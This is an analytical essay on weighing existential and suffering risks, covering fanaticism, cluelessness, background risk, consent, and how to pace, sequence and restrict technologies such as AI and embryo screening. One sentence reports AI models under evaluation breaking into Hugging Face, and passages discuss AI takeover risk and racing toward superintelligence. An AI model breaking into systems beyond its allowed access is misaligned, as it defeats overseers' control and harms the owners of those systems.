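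Every theory of how to weigh tiny chances of enormous payoffs has an unwelcome feature. A reckless theory recommends giving up a certain good for a gamble that will almost certainly yield nothing, if the possible prize is large enough. A timid theory sometimes allows people to refuse a slightly riskier gamble, no matter how much larger its prize is. The only alternative is to hold that each gamble in a series can be better than the one before, even though the last is not better than the first.

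Wilkinson uses a similar chain of swaps to argue for fanaticism, though he admits that an opponent could reject one of the swaps without giving up much. He relies more on what timid views imply about distant events. Suppose someone avoids fanaticism by capping how much value the universe can contain. If the ancient Egyptians had wonderful lives, the universe may already be nearer the cap, and a vast future would add less. Whether to fund positronium research would then depend partly on archaeological evidence about their lives. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends this argument against later objections.

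Beckstead and Thomas think recklessness has serious problems too. A reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite reward above every finite good, including 10^58 lives. Anyone who followed it consistently would neglect pandemics and AI in favour of whatever had the best odds of producing eternal bliss, so recklessness is a poor basis for giving priority to p-risks.

In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), Eric Schwitzgebel responds to the paradox by arguing that people can set the theory aside when values are huge, because it fails there. An assessor still needs to know roughly where it starts to fail. Tarsney (2026) offers some help in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*. He thinks rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme gambles but usually requires people to follow expected value in less extreme ones. His reason is that nobody knows, to within billions of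 lives' worth, how much good and bad the world already contains, for example in the lives of past animals. Given this uncertainty, the option with the higher expected value often gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given total value, and a better chance of reaching some totals.

A long shot at a vast prize beats a certain benefit roughly when its chance of success exceeds the certain benefit divided by the spread of the uncertainty. If the spread is a billion lives, a better than one-in-a-billion chance of the prize beats saving one life for certain. At much longer odds, people may choose either option. For example, they don't have to wear full protective equipment to work every day in case they are carrying an unknown pathogen that could end humanity.

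Many technology choices don't involve tiny probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave 6%. A government that could remove a tenth of the lower risk would have a one in 1,000 chance of preventing extinction, and regulators of aircraft and reactors routinely act on much smaller risks. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, observes that it is hard to find a view on which mainstream longtermist projects aren't worthwhile but wearing seatbelts and voting are. The objection to acting on tiny probabilities is decisive only against people who would still put extinction first if their chance of preventing it were one in a quadrillion.

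### Not knowing whether an action helps

A one in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe is worth much less if the same action has a similar chance of causing one. In her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about long-run effects. In simple cluelessness, as when someone helps a stranger across the road, there is no more reason to expect good long-run effects than bad ones, so people can ignore those effects when deciding. In complex cluelessness, there are reasons to expect one option's unforeseeable effects to be systematically better than another's, other reasons to expect them to be systematically worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

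A treaty to slow down AI is a plausible example of cluelessness about long-run effects. It would give researchers time to learn how to control AI systems, but it might also hand the lead to whichever government cheated, or create an enforcement agency that later abused its power. An assessor might be unable to say whether the treaty would make the future 8 points better or 5 points worse. If the treaty were also certain to save a thousand lives, an assessor who had judged the options exactly equal should now support it, but a clueless one still would not know what to do.

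*The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* (DiGiovanni, 2025) extends this problem. Calculating an expected value requires a list of possible outcomes, but people have not thought of many of the outcomes that may matter most and have only a vague idea of others. Someone in 1850 listing the long-run effects of electrical research would not have included digital minds.

As an invented example, suppose a safety programme looks 2 points better than doing nothing across the outcomes an assessor can describe, and she gives a 30% probability to outcomes she cannot describe. The known outcomes contribute 1.4 points (70% of 2). If the programme could be anything from 10 points worse to 10 points better in the unknown outcomes, its total effect is between −1.6 and +4.4. To be sure that the programme helps, she would have to know that it is no more than about 4.7 points worse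 than doing nothing in the unknown outcomes.

An impartial altruist choosing between two options could assume that their unknown effects cancel out, but DiGiovanni sees no good reason to expect this. On this view, she has no grounds for ranking the options, even as equally good. Unlike the worry that effects fade over time, this problem gets worse the longer they last.

Cluelessness does not favour more familiar kinds of charity, at least for someone who counts all consequences. Saving children from malaria also changes population growth, economies and the number of farmed animals, and nobody knows what effects those changes will have over a thousand years. DiGiovanni and three co-authors have explored a response called bracketing, in which people set aside the consequences they are clueless about and choose according to the rest. Bracketing would often favour helping people alive now.

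DiGiovanni's conclusion seems too strong for the simplest cases. The people who eradicated smallpox had no idea what the world would be like in a million years, but it is hard to believe they had no reason to go ahead. DiGiovanni could reply that they had excellent reasons concerning the people they saved, and only lacked reasons from an impartial point of view. DiGiovanni's argument is strongest against plans to rearrange the whole world for the sake of its distant future. It is weaker against measures that let later, better-informed people change course, although those people could still choose something terrible.

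### Whether survival buys much time

Even a policy known to reduce the risk of extinction may do far less good than Bostrom's figures suggest. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that longtermists often treat risk over the whole future as if people today could control it, ignore the other risks that remain, and neglect how populations shrink and grow.

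Bostrom's example of a reduction of one millionth of a percentage point is less modest than it looks. For humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting another billion years, the risk of extinction would have to fall below about two in a million per century and stay there for ten million centuries. Many longtermists put the present risk at 15% to 20% a century, so this would be an enormous reduction, and future generations would have to achieve almost all of it.

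If the risk is r in every century, the expected number of future centuries is

(1 − r) / r

If the risk is 20% every century, people can expect to survive 4 centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk but none of the later risk would raise that to 5, because they would be certain to survive this century and could still expect 4 more after it. At 1% a century, doing this would raise the number from 99 to 100. The gain is always one century, so believing that the world is very dangerous does not make removing this century's risk any more valuable.

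Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19% removes a twentieth of that risk and therefore gains a twentieth of a century. With Bostrom's population of a billion people who each live for 100 years, that equals 50 million lives. His original reasoning would put the gain at 100 trillion lives.

Thorstad applies this to a 2017 study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who imagined spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of extinction from biological causes by a hundredth of its level. They assumed that Earth's population would otherwise stay at 10 billion for a million years. The last two columns below include other risks and assume that the money reduces biological risk only in this century.

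| Biological risk per century | Original cost per year of life | If total risk is 20% a century | If total risk is 1% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $250 to $1,000 | $50 or less |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $60,000 to $3.1 million | $3,000 to $150,000 |

Thorstad uses figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell to estimate that the best global health programmes add a year of life for about $100. Only one of his six revised estimates beats that. Governments commonly value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so the spending would still be good public policy on several of the other estimates.

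The results are very different if the risk later falls. The next table assumes that the risk stays at 20% a century for some time and then drops permanently to 0.01%.

| How long risk stays at 20% | Expected future centuries | If people remove this century's risk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forever | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 50 centuries | 4.1 | 5.2 | 1 |
| 20 centuries | 119 | 149 | 30 |
| 10 centuries | 1,077 | 1,346 | 269 |
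| This century only | 8,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

Longtermists who expect risk to drop early call the present the "time of perils". They think humanity will become wiser or spread to other planets, so that no single disaster can reach everyone. Even an assessor who gives this drop a 1% chance of happening after this century, and otherwise expects a risk of 20% forever, would calculate an expected gain of about 21 centuries.

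Thorstad refutes the claim that high risk by itself makes prevention overwhelmingly valuable, but prevention keeps much of that value if there is a fair chance of lasting safety. How safety is achieved also matters, since a permanent world government might lower the risk but lock in a bad future.

### Whose potential, and who decides

A longer future is a gain only if it is worth having, and people disagree about what would make it so. Cremer and Kemp point out that under Bostrom's definition, a society that lived fairly and sustainably on Earth for a billion years, without major new technology, would count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Most people would probably find this bizarre. Ord hopes to avoid such disputes by making humanity safe before holding a "Long Reflection" on its potential. Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody can identify threats to humanity's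 potential without first having some idea of what that potential is.

Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be true. People with other values can also fear a permanent loss of potential, but different values can lead to different lists of risks. If one official fears that humanity will never leave Earth and another fears that it will, they need a political decision, not a probability estimate. Cremer and Kemp would study what might cause extinction or global catastrophe separately from arguing about which futures are good, and would begin that argument with dystopias that nearly everyone rejects.

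Cremer and Kemp also object that vast stakes can be used to justify dangerous acts. If 10^16 lives lie ahead, a policy that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save 10 million lives in expectation. By that arithmetic, the policy would be justified even if it killed a million people. They call harm caused by the response to a threat "response risk". One of their examples is Bostrom's proposal for universal surveillance, which an authoritarian state could take over. Another is Ord's support for research into safe artificial general intelligence. Ord considers AI the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, yet they say he recommends this research instead of delaying or stopping development.

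Longtermists can reply that nobody could know that killing a million people would lower the risk by one in a billion, and that a sensible person would refuse to kill them anyway. Both points are right, but the second depends on the restraint of whoever does the calculation, and a frightened government may have none. The objection therefore supports stricter rules for anyone who cites the far future to justify coercion. Cremer and Kemp want much wider public deliberation about which risks are worth taking.

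### How bad people think extinction would be

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested public opinion with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no deaths, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The first difference involves four times as many deaths, so people who chose the second seemed to think that extinction is uniquely bad because only extinction would deprive humanity of its future.

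The experimenters also tried several variations. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad in samples of 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause.

| Version | British adults | American adults | Students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
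| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Humanity, if it survives, has a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and tend to overlook the long run. The zebra result supports this, since people presumably feel less for each zebra. The reminder is weaker evidence because it told participants what to think about, and some may simply have complied. The last version told participants to assume a wonderful future, which is what longtermists need to show. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, 78% called extinction bad, but on average they expected the future to be only about as good as the present. Many people may therefore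 agree with longtermists about the value of a wonderful future without expecting one.

The later paper *How Important Is the End of Humanity?*, by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but people thought it would have to be about 30% before prevention became the very highest priority. These results show public support for a moderate priority, not a strong one. Neither set of studies asked about a contented civilisation stuck at 5% of its potential, or about suffering on other planets.

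### Imposing risks on people who cannot consent

Majority support would not settle what risks people may impose on others for the sake of the future. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) asks who bears a risk, whether they agreed to it, who decides, and who stands to gain, rather than adding up benefits and harms. It seems right to drive a little too fast to get an injured person to hospital, even though this slightly endangers pedestrians, but wrong to do so only to make someone's pleasure more intense. Knutsson calls a benefit that does not reduce anything bad a "pure benefit", and thinks risking someone's extreme suffering for one is especially hard to justify.

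Settling space to create vast numbers of happy beings has every feature that troubles him. It would impose a risk of suffering on others, who have not agreed to it and have no say. They are also unlikely to be the ones who would benefit, because a terrible future and a wonderful one would contain different individuals.

Knutsson does not think the absence of happy beings is a disaster, and gives the example of a lifeless planet, which he thinks nobody needs to do anything about. Extinction matters to him mainly because people would suffer and die, so ten billion deaths are worse than ten million only because more people die. He also sees something selfish in a generation that protects its own survival by exposing later ones to great harm. He concludes that, in practice, measures to prevent extinction or create a valuable future should generally not increase the risk of severe, large-scale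 suffering.

Taken strictly, that rule would forbid almost everything that keeps humanity alive. In the earlier example, a vaccine that cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 9% would raise the chance of a terrible future from 1% to about 1.01%, only because humanity would be more likely to survive. The vaccine would also save the lives of people who exist now, which prevents serious harm and so is hardly a pure benefit. Parents who have a child also expose someone to a risk of terrible suffering without consent. Knutsson suggests that not creating someone may be easier to justify than creating them, but most people do not think ordinary parents do anything wrong.

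A weaker version of the rule is much more convincing. People who want a large and happy future should not pursue it in ways that make a terrible one substantially more likely when they have a safer route. Someone can accept this without sharing Knutsson's doubts about whether positive value exists.

### People who need help now

Knutsson treats illness, famine and bereavement as "personal disasters", and judges whether anything else is more important by comparing it with preventing them. Their victims have strong claims to help. A child with malaria exists, is suffering now and would probably recover with treatment. Curing chronic pain also creates very little risk for anyone else. Some philosophers also think something is wrong with a person who can see such suffering and be more concerned about the year 3000.

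Defenders of extinction prevention usually reply that people who live later matter just as much, but they can also point out that extinction would kill the people who need help today. GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life. If $100 billion could lower the chance of extinction this century by one percentage point, each $5,000 of it would prevent about four deaths in expectation among the 8.2 billion people now alive. That is more than bed nets would prevent for the same money, even without counting anyone in the future.

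That result depends on the assumed price. Suppose biological extinction risk is 0.1% this century and $250 billion removes only a hundredth of it. Then $5,000 prevents about 0.0016 deaths, and the same money spent on nets prevents around 600 times as many. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, so moving all the money in either direction would be hard to defend.

Technology choices are often easier than this, because they may take very little from people in need. For example, refraining from making mirror bacteria doesn't deprive anyone of a bed net. Some measures also help people both now and in the future. Knutsson suggests helping victims of wars of aggression in ways that make them better able to defend themselves, since this relieves suffering now and may discourage later wars that could lead to an s-risk. The conflict is sharpest when caution delays a treatment, because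 the patients waiting for it may have no other option.

### Which risks the objections count against

| Objection | Against priority for p-risks | Against priority for s-risks |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny probabilities | Weak for extinction | Strong for the most extreme cases |
| Cluelessness | Strong | Strong |
| Continuing background risk | Strong unless the risk later falls | Weaker if suffering grows quickly |
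| Contested values | Strong for mediocre futures, weak for extinction | Weak |
| Risk without consent | Strong if prevention makes terrible futures likelier | None; it favours preventing them |
| People in need now | Weaker for extinction, which would kill them too | Strong |

Tiny probabilities make it particularly hard to decide how much priority s-risks (risks of large-scale suffering) deserve. A person can avoid chasing minute chances of paradise by holding that there is a limit to how good things can get. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that there is a similar limit to how bad things can get. Someone who accepts only the first limit cannot ignore a one in 10^50 chance of hell, even though they can ignore the same chance of heaven. Probability estimates are also least reliable for s-risks.

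Thorstad's arithmetic applies to lock-in as well as extinction. If civilisation is expected to last only four more centuries, so is a tyranny that nobody can overthrow. But the severity of an s-risk may depend more on how many beings suffer than on how long it lasts, and people could copy digital minds fast enough to cause vast suffering within a few decades.

Of the objections, only cluelessness could remove the priority entirely, and for anyone who counts every consequence, it could also undermine the case for bed nets. The others mostly reduce the stakes from astronomical to very large. A 0.1% chance of extinction this century means about 8 million expected deaths among people now alive. That is reason enough for governments to spend heavily on prevention, whatever they think about posthumanity or simulated lives. This argument gives less support to acting on s-risks, because few of their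 potential victims are alive today. The case for acting on them is strongest where a safeguard is inexpensive and worth having anyway, such as checking whether AI systems can suffer before an industry depends on them. A moderate priority of this kind would not justify irreversible coercive measures that are worthwhile only if the highest estimates of the future's value are right.

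## Choosing the pace, order and access of a technology

A government or company that gives these risks moderate priority still has to decide how to handle a particular technology. It can go ahead, delay, develop something else first, widen or restrict access, or make its commitment temporary. It can also combine these options, for example by restricting access for five years while it funds a defence.

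| Option | Failure it addresses | Cost | How it can backfire | Early sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | Losing something valuable | People bear the remaining risk | An industry comes to depend on a harmful practice | Companies fight checks they once accepted |
| Delay | Arrival before safeguards | People go without the benefits | Work moves to less careful developers | Researchers leave, and safety work does not speed up |
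| Change the order | Arrival before a remedy | Other research loses money and talent | Protective research speeds up the danger | Developers of the dangerous technology adopt the results first |
| Widen access | Control by a few | Each new holder might misuse it | One user does irreversible harm | Attempts at misuse rise with the number of users |
| Restrict access | Too many dangerous holders | Legitimate users lose out | Those with access shut everyone else out for good | Insiders get exemptions from audits |
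| Make it temporary | Locking in a mistake | Repeated negotiation | The holders of a power control its renewal | Officials postpone the first review |

It is best to agree on the signs in advance, before anyone's career or fortune depends on ignoring them.

One compromise between wide and restricted access is to let defenders use a technology first. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models this for open-weight AI. The chance that the chosen defenders have put the AI to use by the end of a head start of length τ is 1 − e^(−μτ), where μ is the rate at which they do so. If they need six months on average, a three-month head start gives them a 39% chance and a year gives them 86%. Another three months would add only 5 percentage points, but the paper assumes that everyone else loses as much from each month of delay as from the one before. A short head start is therefore easier to justify than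 a long one.

### Developing protection first

Sandbrink, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) set out differential technology development in a paper that Sandberg's chapter is partly based on. They recommend considering technologies together and asking which ones make others less dangerous. Safety technologies, such as coded locks on nuclear weapons, modify the dangerous technology itself. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, reduce the harm without changing the dangerous technology. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk.

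Solar power is the best-known substitute. According to Sandberg, the price of solar modules falls by about 20% each time cumulative shipments double, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90%. Governments that paid for expensive early panels helped make later ones cheap. Safety features work better when designers include them from the start. The armed forces resented the nuclear locks, installed them slowly and may have set the codes to a row of zeros.

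This approach also needs less agreement than a ban. If 20 laboratories each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous experiment to be safe, there is a 64% chance that at least one will run it. But if 20 funders each have only a 10% chance of recognising a good defensive project, there is an 88% chance that at least one will pay for it.

The main objection is that people often can't tell protective work from dangerous work. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers later used it to design a stealth bomber. Some research is both, even when everyone understands it. Methods that make AI systems reliably obedient protect people from rogue AI, but they would also give a coup leader loyal soldiers.

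Sandberg replies that such judgments are often unreliable but not hopeless. They are easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, as when researchers make a virus more transmissible, or when the technology improves gradually or spreads slowly. His best example is encryption that quantum computers cannot break, because the threat is foreseeable and the remedy acts on it directly. He expects the approach to work less well for general-purpose technologies, although he recommends it for AI.

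A project with mixed effects can still be worthwhile if it shortens the dangerous period. If research brings a remedy forward by three years and the danger by one, people spend two fewer years exposed. If it instead brings the danger forward by four years, they spend one more year exposed. The objection is therefore strong against funding "AI safety" as a single category, but much weaker against funding vaccines or the screening of DNA orders.

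Sandbrink and colleagues later described their principle as one way to generate policy options, which officials should then examine more broadly. The published version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), no longer uses the original name.

### Delay and its cost to people alive now

Delay gives protective research more time, but people die while they wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure ageing and most diseases. If everyone then had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. People now have about 40 years left on average. Launching superintelligence immediately, instead of never, therefore raises their life expectancy if

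(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any x below about 97%.

The more realistic choice is when to launch. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of killing everyone if the launch happens today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the model recommends launching at once. It produces these delays:

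| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, a long wait makes sense only if safety improves at a moderate pace, because waiting is pointless when progress is very slow and needn't last long when it is very fast. When waiting is best, the acceptable risk at launch depends only on how fast safety improves. If it improves by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to about 19%.

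These results depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom sets it at one in 40 a year, which gives the right average remaining lifespan but puts too many deaths in the early years. In his model, 22% of people now alive would die within ten years, compared with about 8% at the actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 0.76% of people a year. Using the actual rate raises the recommended delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year from 8 months to about 11 years. The delay would be somewhat shorter in practice, because the death rate would rise as those people aged, but the case for haste is still weaker than the table suggests.

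Bostrom considers only people who already exist, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom finds it irresponsible to restrict the analysis to existing people, because policymakers may take the conclusion literally. He objects that most people also care about future generations, and that few would accept a large risk of dying soon for a chance to live to 1,000. He would require a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone built superintelligence, and criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning consent.

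Bostrom's result leaves out future people, and counting them can reverse it. On his earlier estimate of 10^16 future lives, removing one percentage point of extinction risk would justify about 1.6 million years of delay, or about 160 years if future people count one ten-thousandth as much as present people. Thorstad's argument about continuing risk would shrink these figures enormously, so they do not settle the question. Bostrom also sets aside digital minds, which excludes many s-risks.

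Haggstrom's demand for consent is reasonable for an irreversible gamble with everyone's life, but he does not discuss the risk that a healthy majority could vote to make the dying wait. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor generally have the most to gain from an early launch.

### When to pause, and who would stop

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI is built, when researchers can study the real system. He therefore recommends moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, a policy he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The length of the pause would depend on test results.

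Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a danger that is already present during development, so a late pause cannot undo the risks already taken. In his scenario, the final system is 57 times as dangerous as the monthly ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. This takes at least 17 months, even with all computing power devoted to safety. Development can last 30 months before a rival catches up. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, developers cannot both stay under the ceiling and meet the deadline.

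One of Gan's solutions is to do safety research first and then follow the original development path. Because computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, a laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers, instead of half, to follow that path, and it can use many of the rest for safety. In one version, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These percentages are only illustrative because the inputs are judgments by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. But Gan's assumption that models can be dangerous before release has some support, since models that OpenAI was still evaluating broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

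Either kind of pause is difficult when a rival is close behind. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that developers who worry most about a rival's poor safety have the strongest incentive to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model of two competing states, pausing becomes each state's best choice once it considers a catastrophe bad enough, though fear that the other will win can still outweigh this concern when the two are nearly level.

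Bostrom prefers that the leading AI developer use its lead to pause, because such a pause needs no enforcement agency and ends when a competitor catches up. It may last only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but an exemption for national security would move the work into the military. A global ban could close that loophole, but it could also become permanent or create a totalitarian enforcer. If chips and algorithms kept improving during any pause, progress afterwards could be dangerously abrupt. Early signs of these problems would include a draft law with a military exemption or rapidly growing stocks of idle chips.

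### Expiry dates, shared power and space

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes ways to delay decisions that might otherwise become permanent. Major new laws and institutions would expire after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless legislators renewed them. They could also expire after a fixed amount of computation, in case AI compressed centuries of change into a few years. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued that every law should expire after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements, which made other countries more willing to join the United States. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later and took another four.

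Forethought considers expiry dates especially suitable for rules on AI rights, space resources and the governance of any project to build AGI. Expiry dates are less suitable for safeguards. If a ban on mirror bacteria lapsed because legislators could not agree, one laboratory could do irreversible harm before the legislators tried again. A sensible rule would end special powers by default but keep protections against irreversible harm until someone replaces them.

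Forethought also wants to stop any single country from dominating the world after AGI. Democratic allies of the United States could build more data centres and advanced chip factories to gain bargaining power. The United States could promise to share the benefits, on the reasoning that 80% of a vast fortune is better than an 80% chance of all of it. This aim conflicts with slowing down, because a country with a long lead can slow down more easily. Forethought's compromise is a lead held by several democracies, or by one country that divides power among many companies and institutions.

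Forethought acknowledges an argument for concentrating power in one ruler. Suppose a good future requires five correct decisions. If five independent groups each have a 50% chance of getting theirs right, all five succeed only 3% of the time. A single ruler who has a 40% chance of getting all five right, and otherwise gets all five wrong, does far better. But this calculation assumes that every failure is worth zero, and a bad ruler might create something much worse than extinction. Forethought adds that people who want to empower the most responsible leader may conclude that they are that leader.

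Forethought would delay large-scale claims in space. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so whoever captured much of it could outgrow everyone else without a war. A treaty could make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. Restrictions could also begin automatically, for example when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. That may be too late, because a space economy that doubled every six months would grow from 1% to the size of Earth's present economy in a little over three years, less time than Intelsat's members needed to negotiate. Governments should therefore settle the rules before the trigger, while few companies have anything to lose. National laws that recognise large private claims would be a sign that the delay was failing.

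### Measures that both sides can support

People who give priority to p-risks and people who give priority to s-risks can support many of the same measures.

| Measure | For p-risk reducers | For s-risk reducers |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing permanent one-party or one-person rule | Keeps better futures possible | Restrains cruel rulers |
| Reducing conflict between great powers | Prevents disasters | Makes threats less likely |
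| Testing AI systems for suffering | Prevents a lasting moral mistake | Prevents suffering directly |
| Making AI follow human values | Reduces takeover risk | Helps, unless it leads to near misses |
| Building disaster shelters | Makes survival likelier | May lead to worse futures |
| Settling space quickly | Some see it as protection | Multiplies whatever goes wrong |

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, people disagree about shelters because survivors who rebuilt civilisation might have worse values and fiercer arms races than people have now. It compares preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets for possible futures, some of which are horrifying. Whether preventing extinction is worthwhile then depends on how heavily a person weighs suffering. Someone who expects 20 units of happiness for each unit of suffering should favour it if they think 10 units of happiness are enough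 to outweigh one of suffering, but not if they think it takes 50.

Even then, the Center recommends cooperating with people who want humanity to have a vast future. Suppose a shelter is worth 10 points to one donor and minus 6 to another, while preventing a war is worth 8 to the first and 7 to the second. If the first donor switches to war prevention, the first loses only 2 points and the second gains 13, so the second could offer something in return and still benefit. Research on surrogate goals might be part of such a bargain, since people with almost any values would prefer threats to do less harm. A bargain is unlikely with someone who thinks every future containing extreme suffering is worse than extinction, but few of the measures that both sides now support need that person's agreement.

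### A government decides about embryo screening

A hypothetical country has 500,000 births a year, 3% of them through IVF. Its government already pays to test embryos for serious single-gene diseases and must decide whether to fund polygenic screening for everyone, restrict it, or wait.

A single round of genetic selection gives little reason for alarm on the test of persistence, because ordinary marriage soon dilutes its effects. But a policy might last longer than its genetic effects. *The worsening divergence of biotechnology* observes that once a society has labelled a technology too risky, new evidence rarely changes that judgment, and cites European resistance to genetically modified crops. A ban that ministers intend to be temporary could therefore remain in place after the reasons for it no longer apply.

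The danger with embryo selection is that too few people will have access, since no parent can cause a catastrophe by choosing an embryo. A hereditary class would form only if users and non-users married separately for centuries, so the government can wait five years before funding the polygenic scores used to choose embryos. Funding should also wait until the scores improve for people without European ancestry, for whom they still predict less well. The children have no say in whether their parents use the scores, which is a reason to limit public money to preventing serious disease.

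The main way embryo screening could lead to an s-risk, meaning suffering on a vast scale, is through a cruel and durable regime that selects children for obedience, because screening creates no new kind of being that might suffer. Public funding could make such selection easier by giving officials a list of approved traits and a national genetic database. The law should forbid the state to require or reward screening, or to choose what is screened for beyond serious diseases, and clinics should hold the data.

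Neither p-risk nor s-risk settles the question, so the government should decide it on ordinary medical costs and benefits. Suppose screening costs $2,500 per birth and cuts the lifetime risk of a serious disease from 10% to 7%. For the 15,000 IVF births, the government would spend $37.5 million a year and prevent 450 cases, at about $83,000 each. If the score worked only half as well between siblings as between strangers, the cost per case would double to $167,000. Universal access would require IVF for the other 485,000 births too. At $20,000 per additional IVF birth, the whole programme would cost about $11 billion a year, or $730,000 per case prevented.

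The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Emerging biotechnologies* recommends comparing a technology with other ways of reaching the same goal. Here, the alternatives include treating the disease in adults, who can consent and would benefit much sooner. The Council also favours flexibility when outcomes are uncertain.

The best choice on these assumptions is to wait for five years before funding polygenic screening. Clinics could continue to sell it, provided they told parents how little it predicts. Meanwhile, the government should pay researchers to check, in existing health records, whether the scores identify which of two adult siblings became ill. This would not take decades, because the siblings have already grown up. Some families would miss a real benefit during the wait, and these findings would change the decision:

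| Finding | New decision |
|---|---|
| Scores predict serious disease between siblings, in every ancestry group, at a reasonable cost | Fund screening for all IVF patients |
| Selecting against one disease often raises the risk of another | Restrict the scores concerned |
| Rich users rarely marry outsiders and keep selecting for generations | Widen access, or restrict selection for advantage |
| Officials reward parents for choosing obedient or aggressive children | Stop the state programme and protect private choice |
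| Scientists can safely make eggs and sperm from embryonic cells | Hold the review immediately |

The last finding is the most urgent because repeated selection in a laboratory could have a much larger effect, and the first families might buy it before the scheduled review.
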